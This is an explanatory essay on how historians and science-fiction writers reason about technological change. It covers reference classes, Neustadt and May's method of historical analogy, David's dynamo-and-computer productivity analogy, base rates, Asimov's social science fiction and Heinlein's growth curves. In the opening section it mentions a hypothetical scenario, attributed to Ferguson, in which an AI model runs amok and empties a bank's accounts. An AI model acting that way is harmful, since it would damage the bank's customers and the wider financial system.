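# How historians and science-fiction writers reason about technological change, and how to use both when thinking about advanced AI

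## What historians and novelists do when they talk about the future

In his August 2026 column *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson said he would take science fiction as his guide to artificial intelligence, since history was "pretty much dead". The phrase was half a joke, referring to *The Death of History*, an essay from the month before in which he and the AI researcher John-Clark Levin conceded that historians were losing the fight against Holocaust denial. But Ferguson also had a serious reason for turning to science fiction, which was that no earlier invention could have replaced human beings altogether. His choice raises the question of what history and science fiction are each good for.

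Historians study what happened and why. Some specialise in technology and ask how an invention came to take the form it did and how people's lives changed along with it. Science-fiction writers imagine something that does not exist, or a world unlike ours, and tell a story about people who live with it. Neither group's main work is forecasting, but people who argue about AI borrow from both. Five terms make this borrowing easier.

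- A *prediction* is a statement that something will happen, definite enough for someone to check later. "AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by 2031" is a prediction, provided people can agree on how to measure it. Elon Musk's version, in an interview that Ferguson quotes, was that AI "may" do so in around five years, and no outcome could contradict that.
- A *scenario* is a connected story of one way the future could go, which its author offers as plausible and not as what will happen. Ferguson sketches one in which an AI model runs amok, empties the accounts of a medium-sized bank and so perhaps causes a financial crisis.
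- *Transformative AI* means AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Machines that could do nearly every paid job would qualify, and a better spell-checker would not.
- A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable to the one at hand. When Ferguson wonders whether the AI boom will end in a crash, as investment manias do, past investment manias are the reference class.
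- A *speculative premise* is the one or few new things a science-fiction story assumes, from which the writer works out the rest. In Isaac Asimov's "Nightfall" (1941) the stars come out only once every few thousand years.

The reference class a forecaster chooses can determine the forecast. Ada Palmer, a historian and novelist, argues in Liu, Palmer and Erkers's *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026) that generative AI is one more stage of the computer revolution, along with the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Someone who groups AI with fire or the steam engine will expect a different future from the same facts.

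### Worlds built in words

Thomas Haigh (2011), in *Technology's Other Storytellers*, compared historians of technology with science-fiction writers and found them more alike than either group usually admits. Both tell stories about what happens to a society when people invent and adopt something new, and both build a world in words. Although historians don't make up their worlds as novelists do, they still choose sources from an almost infinite supply, decide which people or groups count as the actors, and arrange the material so that readers can follow it.

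Historians and science-fiction writers also start from similar questions. Aspiring science-fiction writers often hear that every story begins with "What if?" In *Flatland* (1884), for example, Edwin Abbott asked what life would be like in two dimensions. Historians of technology ask how some device came to be the way it is, and Haigh points out that this is only worth asking if things could have gone another way. Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why households did not stick with gas refrigerators, and other historians have asked why Betamax lost to VHS. Each of these is a "what if" about the past. The novelist Harry Turtledove, who writes alternate history (stories in which, say, the South did not lose the American Civil War), says that it uses the same technique as science fiction and differs only in the date of the imagined change.

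Haigh also finds that historians and science-fiction readers share a skill in reading, which is inferring an unfamiliar world from small details. When the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein writes "The door dilated," a practised reader asks what sort of world has doors like that. The historian Carlo Ginzburg did much the same with Inquisition records when he worked out, from a sixteenth-century miller's answers, what the miller must have believed about the universe.

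Historians have to follow evidence, and novelists don't. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood explained the difference in a 1935 lecture included in *The Idea of History*. He argued that historians have to use imagination because their sources leave gaps. If the documents put Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later one, the historian rightly infers a journey that no document mentions. The names of the people Caesar met on the road, and what he said to them, would be a novelist's additions, because nothing in the evidence requires them. Both want a picture that makes sense, in which these people in this situation could hardly have acted otherwise. The historian's picture must also be true, and Collingwood derived three rules from that. Historical events need a place and a date. All histories have to be consistent with each other, because there is only one past, whereas two novels can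 contradict each other. And historians must be able to justify what they write with evidence that people can examine now, such as a page, a building or a fingerprint.

Historians also expect an explanation to rank causes and show how they relate to one another. In *What Is History?*, E. H. Carr imagined an examination question on why revolution broke out in Russia in 1917. A candidate who gives one cause does worse than one who lists a dozen, such as military defeats, the collapse of the wartime economy, the land problem and the fact that Lenin knew his own mind. A real historian would go on to put the list in order.

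Science-fiction writers tend to reason the other way, from one cause to many effects. Haigh observes that they like to present their worlds as the inevitable result of some development, because this helps readers believe in them. Historians of technology have grown suspicious of this way of thinking, which they call technological determinism. It holds that inventions arrive from outside society and force it to change in a fixed way. Anyone who reads fiction for guidance should share this suspicion, because a skilled writer can make a future feel unavoidable whether or not it is likely.

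| | Historian | Science-fiction writer |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Surviving traces of something that happened | A speculative premise |
| A good account | Fits the evidence and the rest of known history; weighs several causes and ranks them | Follows from the premise, hangs together, and holds the reader |
| Produces | An explanation of why events went one way and not another | A scenario, usually seen through characters who live in it |
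| Usual constraints | Gaps in the evidence; criticism from other historians | The need for a plot; what readers of the day find believable |

### Why most historians avoid forecasting

Part of the reason is experience. Haigh writes that historians are exceptionally wary of prediction because they keep coming across old forecasts by marketers, pundits, economists and politicians, almost all of them wrong. This is an impression rather than a count, and it may be a little unfair, since failed forecasts are easier to notice in an archive than ones that came true and now look obvious.

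Historians reason backwards from outcomes. Because they know that the war broke out or the company failed, they can pick out which of the many things happening at the time led to it. Someone looking forward can't do this, because they don't know the outcome. A historian writing about 2050 also has no documents from 2050, so the rule Collingwood thought most important, the appeal to evidence, no longer distinguishes the historian's picture from the novelist's.

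"The historian has no gift of prophecy, and knows it," Collingwood wrote. He argued that people behave in recurring ways only while the same kinds of people keep meeting the same kinds of situation. Feudal barons behaved fairly consistently as long as feudal society lasted, but a differently built society offers only loose analogies to their behaviour. So a pattern found in the past may hold for only one period, and no amount of further evidence from that period will show where it stops holding.

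This is a strong objection to universal laws of history, but a weaker one to modest forecasts. On Collingwood's own account, a pattern holds as long as the social order behind it lasts, so forecasters can use the pattern if they have reason to think the order will last. For example, the OER Project (2019), which publishes history teaching materials, says historians can estimate how long a switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy might take from the time earlier switches took, such as the one from wood to coal. It also warns that contexts and people always change and that details can matter a great deal. This kind of reasoning is hard to apply to transformative AI, which by definition would change the social order.

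Historians' attempts at forecasting have not been encouraging. After communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, Max Beloff judged in *The Dangers of Prophecy* that his fellow historians had done no better than social scientists at predicting what would happen next. He also reviewed his own record, half a century on, and asked whether historians should stick to describing and explaining the past.

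### The people who did describe the future

Peter Bowler, in *A History of the Future*, argues that for roughly the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, popular science writers and novelists shared the work of telling the public what was coming. Magazines such as *Popular Mechanics* in America and *Armchair Science* in Britain reported new inventions and speculated about where they would lead, and the cover art of popular science resembled that of science fiction. Scientists made predictions too, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane did in *Daedalus* (1924), which described how science would transform human life. Often the same person wrote both fiction and popular science. H. G. Wells wrote novels about the future and also explained the latest science to the public. A. M. Low, an inventor who became editor of *Armchair Science*, wrote forecasts for the magazine, two books of forecasts,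 and science-fiction novels.

Bowler uses the word "futurology" for non-fiction about the future, though the term dates from the 1950s and first meant projecting social and economic trends, increasingly by computer. Earlier writers worked more loosely. They couldn't know which possible inventions would succeed, so they chose one that the science of the day made conceivable and asked what would happen if somebody built it. Asimov did this for the *New York Times* in 1964, describing what a world's fair might display fifty years later. Heinlein had done it in fiction in 1941 with "Solution Unsatisfactory", a story about nuclear weapons. Bowler thinks both men made the same imaginative leap, and that Heinlein then added characters and a plot.

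Bowler notes that a perfect society gives a storyteller very little to work with, so a partly grim future makes better fiction. Writers also differed in outlook. Literary novelists with little scientific training, such as Aldous Huxley in *Brave New World*, mostly feared what machines would do to people, while engineers and popular science writers mostly looked forward to it. Bowler attributes later historians' disagreement about the mood of the period to this split, since those who read the novels describe an age of dread, while those who read the magazines find enthusiasm for speed and convenience.

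In *How yesterday imagined tomorrow*, a review of Bowler's book, Marschall (2018) complained that the book rarely covers the cheap fiction magazines and omits writers such as Charlotte Perkins Gilman, whose utopia came from women's rule and not from new machines. The book is a better guide to technically minded British and American writers than to others who imagined the future.

### Why many novelists say they do not predict

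Musk has said that his ideas about the impact of AI come from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. Banks got a laugh at the British Library in 2012 when, asked about the future, he replied that people often mistakenly think novelists like him know anything about it.

Hugo Gernsback, who launched science fiction as a magazine category in the 1920s, claimed that it could apply science and predict the future, and John W. Campbell, the most influential magazine editor of the 1940s, continued to make that claim. By the 1960s, Haigh writes, authors had become uncomfortable with it. Space travel had become real news and proved somewhat disappointing, and a group of British writers known as the New Wave gave up both the claim to predict and the faith in progress. Brian Aldiss, a leading British author, said that prediction was part of the genre's "gaudy misleading label". Ursula K. Le Guin also denied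 that science fiction predicts, in an introduction to one of her novels, and her denial became the best known.

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* entry, the public's most common mistake about science fiction is to believe it is a literature of prediction, which very few of its writers ever claimed. Yet the science-fiction critic Parrinder notes that, from Jules Verne and Wells onwards, people listened to many of these writers as social prophets. Some encouraged it. Arthur C. Clarke declared that only readers and writers of science fiction were competent to discuss the possibilities of the future, though Bowler takes him to have meant that such discussion needs imagination, not that science fiction gets things right.

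The novelist Gwyneth Jones, whom Haigh quotes, gives a commercial reason why stories make poor forecasts. A story's future has to be close to what most people already think likely, or nobody will think the story is any good. The books that seem uncannily accurate to their first readers are therefore the ones that look most dated ten years later. The critic John Clute turned this into a game of ignoring a story's stated date and guessing its "real decade" from the characters' attitudes to sex, business or communism. Haigh played it with Heinlein's work and put most of it in 1890 and the rest in about 1938.

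Kim Stanley Robinson argues in Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* that any forecaster would struggle to predict the future, because many processes are under way at once, at different speeds and often working against one another, and few follow a straight line for long. No single future is already fixed. A novelist can try out a possible one, see how it feels, and ask what people would have to do now to reach it or avoid it. Robinson therefore wants many such futures side by side, and thinks an honest novelist says only that each could happen.

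He does not quite keep to this himself. Later in the article he recommends looking for "dominants", changes with so much momentum that they are close to inevitable, and names climate change as the dominant of his time. He then forecasts that people will modify capitalism, law by law, until it becomes sustainable, though he calls this a guess.

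## Reasoning forward from the past

Robinson chooses his dominants largely by judgement. People who argue from history can show more of their reasoning, because they point to a specific past case and readers can check how well it fits. They usually argue by *historical analogy*, inferring that because a present case resembles a past one, it will turn out similarly. People make these inferences all the time, often in a few words, as when a journalist calls a stock-market boom another 1929.

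The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986), which came out of a course they taught together at Harvard, to help officials reason from the past more carefully. According to the online magazine The Good Men Project, they assumed that policy-makers would draw on historical comparisons with or without help. Their method is to take a past case and write down how it resembles the present, how it differs, and what follows from both. According to *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), a short guide to the method, they thought that a usable past case always exists, even for a situation that looks new. The guide recommends working through several cases.

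### The steps of a historical analogy

Historians seldom describe their reasoning as a procedure, but a careful analogy has roughly six steps. The swine flu scare of 1976, an example from *Thinking in Time*, can illustrate them.

1. State the question precisely enough that the answer could turn out wrong. In 1976 it was whether a flu virus found at an army base in New Jersey would cause a pandemic the following winter.
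2. Choose the past cases. Officials thought of 1918, when influenza killed tens of millions of people. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were more recent and much milder.
3. List the likenesses and differences, as Neustadt and May advised. The new virus resembled the 1918 strain and had killed a young soldier. But doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many of the 1918 victims, and no world war was packing soldiers into troopships.
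4. Identify the cause that produced the past outcome. A flu pandemic needs a virus that spreads easily between people and to which few of them are immune.
5. Ask whether that cause operates now. Few people under fifty had any immunity to the new virus, but nobody had found it spreading outside the base.
6. State the range of outcomes. Here they ran from no outbreak at all, through something like 1957 or 1968, to a repeat of 1918.

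President Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole American population. No pandemic came, and officials halted the programme that December after some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disease. Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary* reports the book's view that officials fixed on 1918 and neglected how 1976 differed. The outcome alone doesn't prove them wrong, since even a small chance of another 1918 might justify a vaccine. But they would have judged that chance better if they had given the milder pandemics equal attention.

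Most of the difficulty is in steps four and five. Any two events have something in common, so a long list of similarities proves little. Yet psychologists have found in experiments that even trivial similarities can sway people's judgement. A similarity matters if it helped cause the past outcome, and a difference matters if it would have prevented that outcome.

### Structure, agency and contingency

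In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Nils Gilman (2026) sorts the causes that Carr wanted historians to rank into three kinds. *Structure* means conditions that change slowly, such as population, natural resources, available technology and long-established institutions. *Agency* means the choices that people and organisations make. *Contingency* means accidents that nobody chose or could have foreseen.

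Gilman's main example is the French Revolution. Its structural causes were the state's weak finances and hatred between social classes. Individual choices also mattered. Gilman credits the minister Jacques Necker with the decision to call the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614, and also mentions the king's decision to flee Paris. The terrible harvest of 1788 was an accident. Gilman says that all three kinds of cause are always present and that the interesting question is what the mix is.

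Anyone who used the Revolution as an analogy for a modern country would first have to decide how much of it was due to structural causes and how much to accident. If the state's finances were the main cause, any government deep in debt has reason to worry. If the Revolution also needed a failed harvest at the worst moment, most indebted governments will probably avoid a revolution. Structural causes are the most likely to recur, because a condition such as heavy public debt lasts for years and turns up in many countries, whereas an outcome that depended on an accident is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

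Gilman thinks that scholars neglect chance. He complains that social theorists since Marx have argued about structure and agency and treated chance as noise. His counter-example is Covid-19, which happened to appear in late 2019, just as Donald Trump was seeking re-election and when mRNA technology, after decades of development, had become good enough to produce a vaccine in months. If the same virus had appeared ten years earlier, people would probably have waited much longer for a vaccine, however well their governments behaved.

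Most people who aren't historians make a different mistake and give leaders too much credit. Gilman repeats a joke that Ronald Reagan's speech at the Berlin Wall caused the Soviet collapse the way a rooster's crowing causes the sunrise.

Gilman's warning to forecasters draws on the history of *modernization theory*, the subject of his book *Mandarins of the Future*. Modernization theorists dominated American social science in the 1950s and 1960s. They identified the structural forces they thought had driven Western development, assumed that the same forces existed in early form nearly everywhere else, and so expected every country to arrive eventually at the same kind of economy and politics. But choices and accidents had also shaped the Western path, and Gilman argues that the theorists were far too confident that other countries would follow it.

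The theorists skipped the fifth step by assuming, without checking, that the cause was operating in the new cases. They also had less evidence than they seemed to, because their dozen Western countries traded with one another, fought one another and copied one another's institutions. Those countries are closer to one case than to twelve independent ones.

Gilman proposes instead that forecasters start by assessing the structural conditions of the present as rigorously as possible. They then write several scenarios in which different choices and accidents act on those conditions, much as the historian David Staley does in what he calls histories of the future. Following the writer Stewart Brand, Gilman notes that a scenario has to seem plausible today or nobody will think hard about it, whereas the real future may be one that nobody would have found plausible. Few people in the summer of 2001,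 for example, would have believed a description of 2026.

This approach is better at curbing overconfidence than at producing forecasts. Gilman gives no rule for how many scenarios to write or how likely to consider each one, so a cautious user could write such a wide range of them that no outcome would count as a surprise. The approach also starts from a prediction, because someone has to judge which present conditions will last. Gilman's list of lasting conditions includes America's relative decline and the spread of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Though a critic of modernization theory, he confidently calls such forces "inexorable".

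### The dynamo and the computer

By the late 1980s American firms had been buying computers for years, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David responded with a much-cited analogy in a short 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". David argued that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which are electrical generators.

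Electricity and computing are both *general-purpose technologies*, meaning they spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. David's study of earlier ones, including the watermill and the steam engine, suggested to him that an economy needs a long time to adjust to such a technology before benefiting much.

Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. The table shows what share of the power driving machinery in American factories came from electric motors in the years after that. The figures up to 1904 are from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), and the later ones are from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

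| Year | Electric share of factory drive |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Productivity took just as long to respond. David used *total factor productivity*, which rises when firms get more output from the same labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The large gains therefore came about forty years after the first power stations.

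The delay came from how steam-powered factories worked, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes in detail. A single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

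The first manufacturers to buy electric motors kept nearly all of this. They disconnected the steam engine and used a motor to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers sorted machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine, called *unit drive*, which let them remove the shafts.

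With unit drive, factories no longer had to support overhead shafts, so the buildings could be light and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright argue that these advantages went well beyond energy savings.

But to get them, a firm usually needed a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still worked. Electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design the new plants, one site at a time, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article. Meanwhile, firms that added motors to their old shafting had more equipment but not much more output, which held measured productivity down.

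In their account of American industry in the 1920s, David and Wright give the labour market nearly as much weight as electricity. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then the immigration laws of the early 1920s cut off the flow. After 1920 the hourly wage in industry, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70% higher than it had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier, workers stayed longer in their jobs, and firms had a stronger reason to reorganise.

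Comparing countries helps to separate the two causes. Britain electrified its factories later than the United States but faster, and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. So electrification seems to have raised productivity even in a country with quite different problems. The British gain was much smaller than the American one, though, and David and Wright attribute this partly to weaker training and schooling.

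Economists still disagree about how much electricity contributed to the productivity speed-up of the 1920s. In David's statistical comparison of industries, electric motors on individual machines accounted for about half of the speed-up. He and Wright also found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, and reasoned that such a general change must have had general causes. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer made new estimates for 1899 to 1941 in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), and found many separate sources of innovation rather than one dominant technology such as electricity. If they are right, David's account of the factories still stands, but what happened in the factories explains less of the national productivity figures.

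### From motors to computers

David then compared the two technologies at the same age. In 1990 the microprocessor was about twenty years old, as the power station had been in 1900, and only about a tenth of firms used computers. In a 2000 paper he added a better measure, computers' share of all the services that American businesses got from their equipment. That share rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 13.8% in 1990, close to the level of factory electrification in the first years of the twentieth century.

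He also thought most firms were using computers the way the Taftville mill had used motors. In 2000 he wrote that many office PCs did little more than imitate the cheap terminals of older mainframes, while the work was still organised in the same way. If the gains depended on reorganising, and firms had hardly begun to do so, it was too soon to be disappointed.

David noted that algebra also gives a reason to expect the largest gains late. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of making something by a fraction *g*, and a share *s* of production has switched to it. Average cost is then proportional to 1 − *gs*, and productivity grows at the rate

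*g* × (speed of switching) ÷ (1 − *gs*).

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, switching is fastest when half of production has changed over. Productivity growth peaks a little later, because average cost keeps falling and the same saving becomes a larger share of it. For a method that halves costs, the peak comes when about 59% of production has switched. American factories passed the halfway mark in electrification at about the time their productivity took off, and computers in 1990 were far short of it.

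David listed differences between computers and motors as well as similarities. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so people send out too much of it and others have to spend time sifting through it. A firm's files and routines don't wear out as a building does, so nothing forces the firm to redesign them. Both differences suggested that computers might take even longer to raise productivity than motors had.

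The economist Jack Triplett pointed to another difference. He argued that computer prices had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity that the older timetable was irrelevant. David cited figures showing that, by one estimate, the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, and the real price of electric power by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948. But his main reply was that the pace of electrification had depended on how hard it was to change everything around the motors, not on price, and he expected the same of computers. Asking whether a difference affects the cause, as David did, is the right way to treat it.

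### What American productivity did next

Productivity growth did pick up after 1995. According to the yearly figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, output per hour grew by an average of about 1.6% a year from 1987 to 1995 and 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2004. The second rate is a little above the 2.8% a year that DeLong (2003), in *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, gave for the post-war boom. Anyone who had concluded from the productivity statistics in 1990 that computers were a failure was wrong. From 2004 to 2007 growth fell back to about 1.7% a year.

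What happened next fits David's analogy loosely. If computers had followed the dynamo's timetable, the productivity surge would have come about forty years after the microprocessor, around 2010, but it was over by then. According to official figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, total factor productivity grew by only 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025.

In a Cato Institute book on slow growth, the economists Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels divided the American economy into 65 industries and found that productivity growth since the early 1970s had been concentrated in those that make information technology, which account for about 2.5% of output. David's explanation would instead lead one to expect large gains among the firms that use computers, once they had reorganised, just as factories had gained from motors that other companies made. Another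 economist, Robert Gordon, attributed nearly two-fifths of the speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s to an ordinary business upswing.

David called himself a cautious optimist. In 2000, with growth already strong, he wrote that the electrical precedent did not imply that a surge had to come, let alone when. In his best numbers, electric motors on individual machines spread at 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers at 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997, but he warned that such close matches are usually coincidence.

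History therefore supported only the narrow claim that a technology can be important and widely visible for decades before it affects national productivity, because people have to rebuild other things around it. The dynamo alone is enough to prove that this can happen, and to refute anyone who says that a technology without early gains must be a failure.

One case can't show how often technologies that start slowly go on to succeed. A forecaster needs a set of cases that includes failures, because a technology that is going to fail also shows no early gains and may look just like a future success for its first twenty years. David chose electricity knowing that it had succeeded. Nuclear power would have been a less encouraging comparison. David himself recalled the early promises that it would make electricity too cheap to meter, and after seventy years it has not done so.

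### Choosing the reference class

Someone with many past cases can calculate a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred within the reference class. If 3 of 20 comparable technologies met expectations, the base rate is 15%. Somebody still has to judge which cases are comparable, even though a base rate looks more objective than an analogy with one memorable case.

The economists Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw drew up criteria for general-purpose technologies, among them wide scope for improvement and many different uses. Their list runs from the waterwheel and the steam engine to lasers, the internet and mass production. David and Wright worried that history might not be long enough to hold so many revolutions. The list also cannot show how likely a new technology is to succeed, because it includes only technologies that spread. A better reference class for judging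 a new invention that people call revolutionary would be the inventions that well-informed people once expected to transform the economy, whether or not they did.

The choice of reference class matters even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose that at the end of 2004 a forecaster wants to know whether American output per hour will grow by more than 2.5% the following year, and has the FRED series back to 1988. The forecaster could reasonably use only the years since 1996, on the grounds that the internet has changed the economy and earlier years no longer apply. Growth exceeded 2.5% in 7 of those 9 years. It would also be reasonable to use the whole series, on the grounds that booms pass, and growth exceeded 2.5% in 8 of those 17 years.

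| Asked at the end of | Reference class | Years above 2.5% | Base rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1996–2004 | 7 of 9 | 78% | Below 2.5% in 2005, 2006 and 2007 |
| 2004 | 1988–2004 | 8 of 17 | 47% | The same |
| 1997 | 1988–1997 | 1 of 10 | 10% | Above 2.5% in each of the next seven years |

The first class makes fast growth likely and the second makes it close to a coin toss. Growth in 2005 was 2.2%, so the wider class did better. It would be a mistake to conclude that wider is always better, however, as the last row of the table makes clear. A forecaster who used every available year at the end of 1997 would have put the chance of fast growth at one in ten, just before seven fast years in a row. (These are today's revised figures, and forecasters at the time had slightly different ones. Neighbouring years also tend to resemble each other, so nine years hold less evidence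 than nine separate cases would.)

In 1997 no selection from those ten years would have made a boom look likely. Even the most recent years didn't help, since growth had been below 2.5% in both 1996 and 1997. The reason to expect a boom had to come from an argument about causes, such as David's argument that computers would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. In 2004 a forecaster choosing between the classes likewise had to judge whether the source of the recent gains was still operating or had run out. A forecaster who doesn't know can at least choose several defensible classes before seeing their base rates, then report the range. For 2005 that would have meant putting the chance of fast growth somewhere between 47% and 78%.

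## Reasoning forward from an invented premise

A forecaster who can find no past case that fits can instead assume that the new technology already exists and work out what people would do with it. Science-fiction writers do this routinely, though with different aims. In his 1953 essay "Social Science Fiction", Isaac Asimov distinguished these aims by imagining three authors in 1880, each writing about the automobile, which nobody had yet built.

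The first author explains the engine, follows the inventor through a string of failures, and ends with the car running at twenty miles an hour, perhaps beating a horse in a race. Asimov called this *gadget* science fiction. The second author, writing *adventure* science fiction, gets the inventing over quickly so that crooks can kidnap the inventor's daughter and his assistant can drive across a desert to rescue her. The third author starts when everybody has a car. An enormous oil industry has grown up, paved roads cross the country, and cities have spread into suburbs. Cars are also killing many people, and somebody has to decide what to do about it. Asimov called this *social* science fiction, meaning fiction about how scientific advances affect people.

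Social science fiction has the most to offer a forecaster, and Asimov thought it much harder to write. He argued that someone in 1880 could have imagined the car as a railway engine without rails, but nothing in their experience would have led them to predict a traffic problem. The science-fiction writer L. Sprague de Camp went back to old novels about the future for the magazine Galaxy (1952) and found that authors writing before the car had mostly missed it. A few thought of electric bicycles and the like, but had no idea how such machines would affect city planning, road-building or social custom.

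### From the car to the traffic jam

Asimov's third author has to reason in roughly five steps.

1. Assume one new thing. Cars exist, they work, and ordinary families can afford them.
2. Hold the rest of the world fixed. People still have the jobs, laws and wishes of 1880. Many would like a garden, and most would like to visit their relations on a Sunday.
3. Ask who uses the new thing and who loses by it. Country doctors and travelling salesmen gain. Stable owners and saddlers lose, and so do children who used to play in the street.
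4. Follow the *second-order effects*, which are the consequences of how people adapt. Those who can drive to work move further out, and shops move after them. Soon a family without a car can't easily buy groceries, so it gets one, and the roads fill up.
5. Look for the point where institutions break. A town constable on foot can keep order among neighbours he knows. He can't do much about a stranger who runs someone over and is ten miles away before anyone has found him.

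The constable's job depended on travel being slow, though nobody had needed to say so. Institutions often depend on something being difficult or expensive. To find where an invention would break them, a writer can ask which of these difficulties or expenses it removes.

Holding the rest of the world fixed makes it possible to trace consequences back to the invented premise. If a writer changes five things at once, nobody can tell which of them produced the suburbs. H. G. Wells made this a rule in a preface from the early 1930s, where he asked for "a rigid exclusion of other marvels from the story". Holding the world fixed also requires the writer to know a good deal about the world as it is. Heinlein's definition of science fiction, which the critic Alexei Panshin quotes, calls for speculation based on adequate knowledge of the real world, past and present.

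But the world can't stay fixed for the whole exercise. Once people have cars, they have a reason to pave the roads, so the writer has to let the roads change. The rule also has a drawback, because real inventions don't arrive one at a time. Cars spread alongside telephones and electric light, and a story about cars alone will miss their combined effects.

### The novum

Literary critics call the speculative premise a *novum*, Latin for "new thing". Darko Suvin, who taught literature in Montreal, took the term from the philosopher Ernst Bloch and used it in his book *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction* (1979). He had described science fiction less exactly in a 1973 interview, *SF and The Left Hand of Darkness*, as literature set in a radically different time or place, or with radically different characters.

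Suvin required the novum to dominate the story, so that the world and the plot depend on it. He also required that readers be able to reason about it as they would about something in nature, which rules out magic that does whatever the author needs at that moment. He did not require the novum to be possible, so faster-than-light travel can qualify if the author works out its consequences consistently.

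The car in Asimov's adventure story fails the first condition, since a faster horse would have saved the girl just as well. Anyone who wants to learn from a story about the future can test it the same way, by removing the new thing or swapping it for something familiar and seeing how much of the plot survives. If nearly all of it does, the author hasn't reasoned from the premise.

### Nerve and imagination

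Arthur C. Clarke, who was trained in physics and wrote both fiction and forecasts, asked why experts so often dismiss a premise before anyone can reason from it. His book *Profiles of the Future* (1962) grew out of essays he began in 1958, according to the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. In it he distinguished two kinds of mistake.

A *failure of nerve* happens when someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who at the start of the twentieth century thought he had shown that powered flight was impractical. In a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke points out that George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others had already worked out the basic facts of aeronautics.

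A *failure of imagination* happens when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of, and no instrument he knew about could have shown them. About twenty-five years later, chemists found that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in light, which let astronomers work out what a star is made of from its spectrum.

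Clarke later used the second phrase more loosely. In a lecture around 1970, he told the story of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who said that Americans might need the telephone but Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer had considered only people who already sent messages as possible users, though he was missing no scientific fact. Clarke's other example was the early critics of the car, who said it would never be much use because there were no roads outside the cities. They had assumed the roads would stay as they were.

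The two failures need different remedies. Newcomb needed only to follow the evidence he had, but Comte could not have predicted the spectroscope from the facts of 1835, however carefully he studied them. Both men wrongly said that something couldn't happen. Clarke had no name for the opposite mistake of expecting things that never come, although his own lecture contains an example, the trained chimpanzee that he thought might solve the servant shortage by 2001.

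### Heinlein's four curves

Robert Heinlein thought that forecasters are nearly always too timid, and in one essay he tried to correct for this with a graph. He wrote it for *Cosmopolitan* between September 1949 and January 1950, but the magazine rejected it, according to The Heinlein Archives' *Pandora's Box*. *Galaxy* printed it in February 1952 as "Where To?"

The graph has one rising line, which Heinlein called the curve of human achievement. It combines many things, including power use, transport speed, the number of scientists and the miles an average person travels in a year. He drew four ways of continuing it and chose the steepest. He wrote that he had no reason, "mathematical, scientific, or historical", to expect anything else, and he told readers to count on at least eight times as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty.

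An eightfold increase in fifty years is three doublings, or one about every seventeen years. If growth is steady at that rate, the four choices give the following results.

| Heinlein's line | What it assumes | Change in the next 50 years, compared with the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress stops now | None |
| 2 | Progress slows down gradually | Less than 2.4 times as much |
| 3 | Progress continues at today's speed | About 2.4 times as much |
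| 4 | Progress keeps accelerating | 8 times as much |

The soundest part of Heinlein's argument is that today's pace of change is faster than the average over the last half-century, so even if the pace only held steady, the next half-century would bring far more change than the last. Many people forecast the next fifty years by thinking back over the last fifty, and if progress has been speeding up, they will guess too low.

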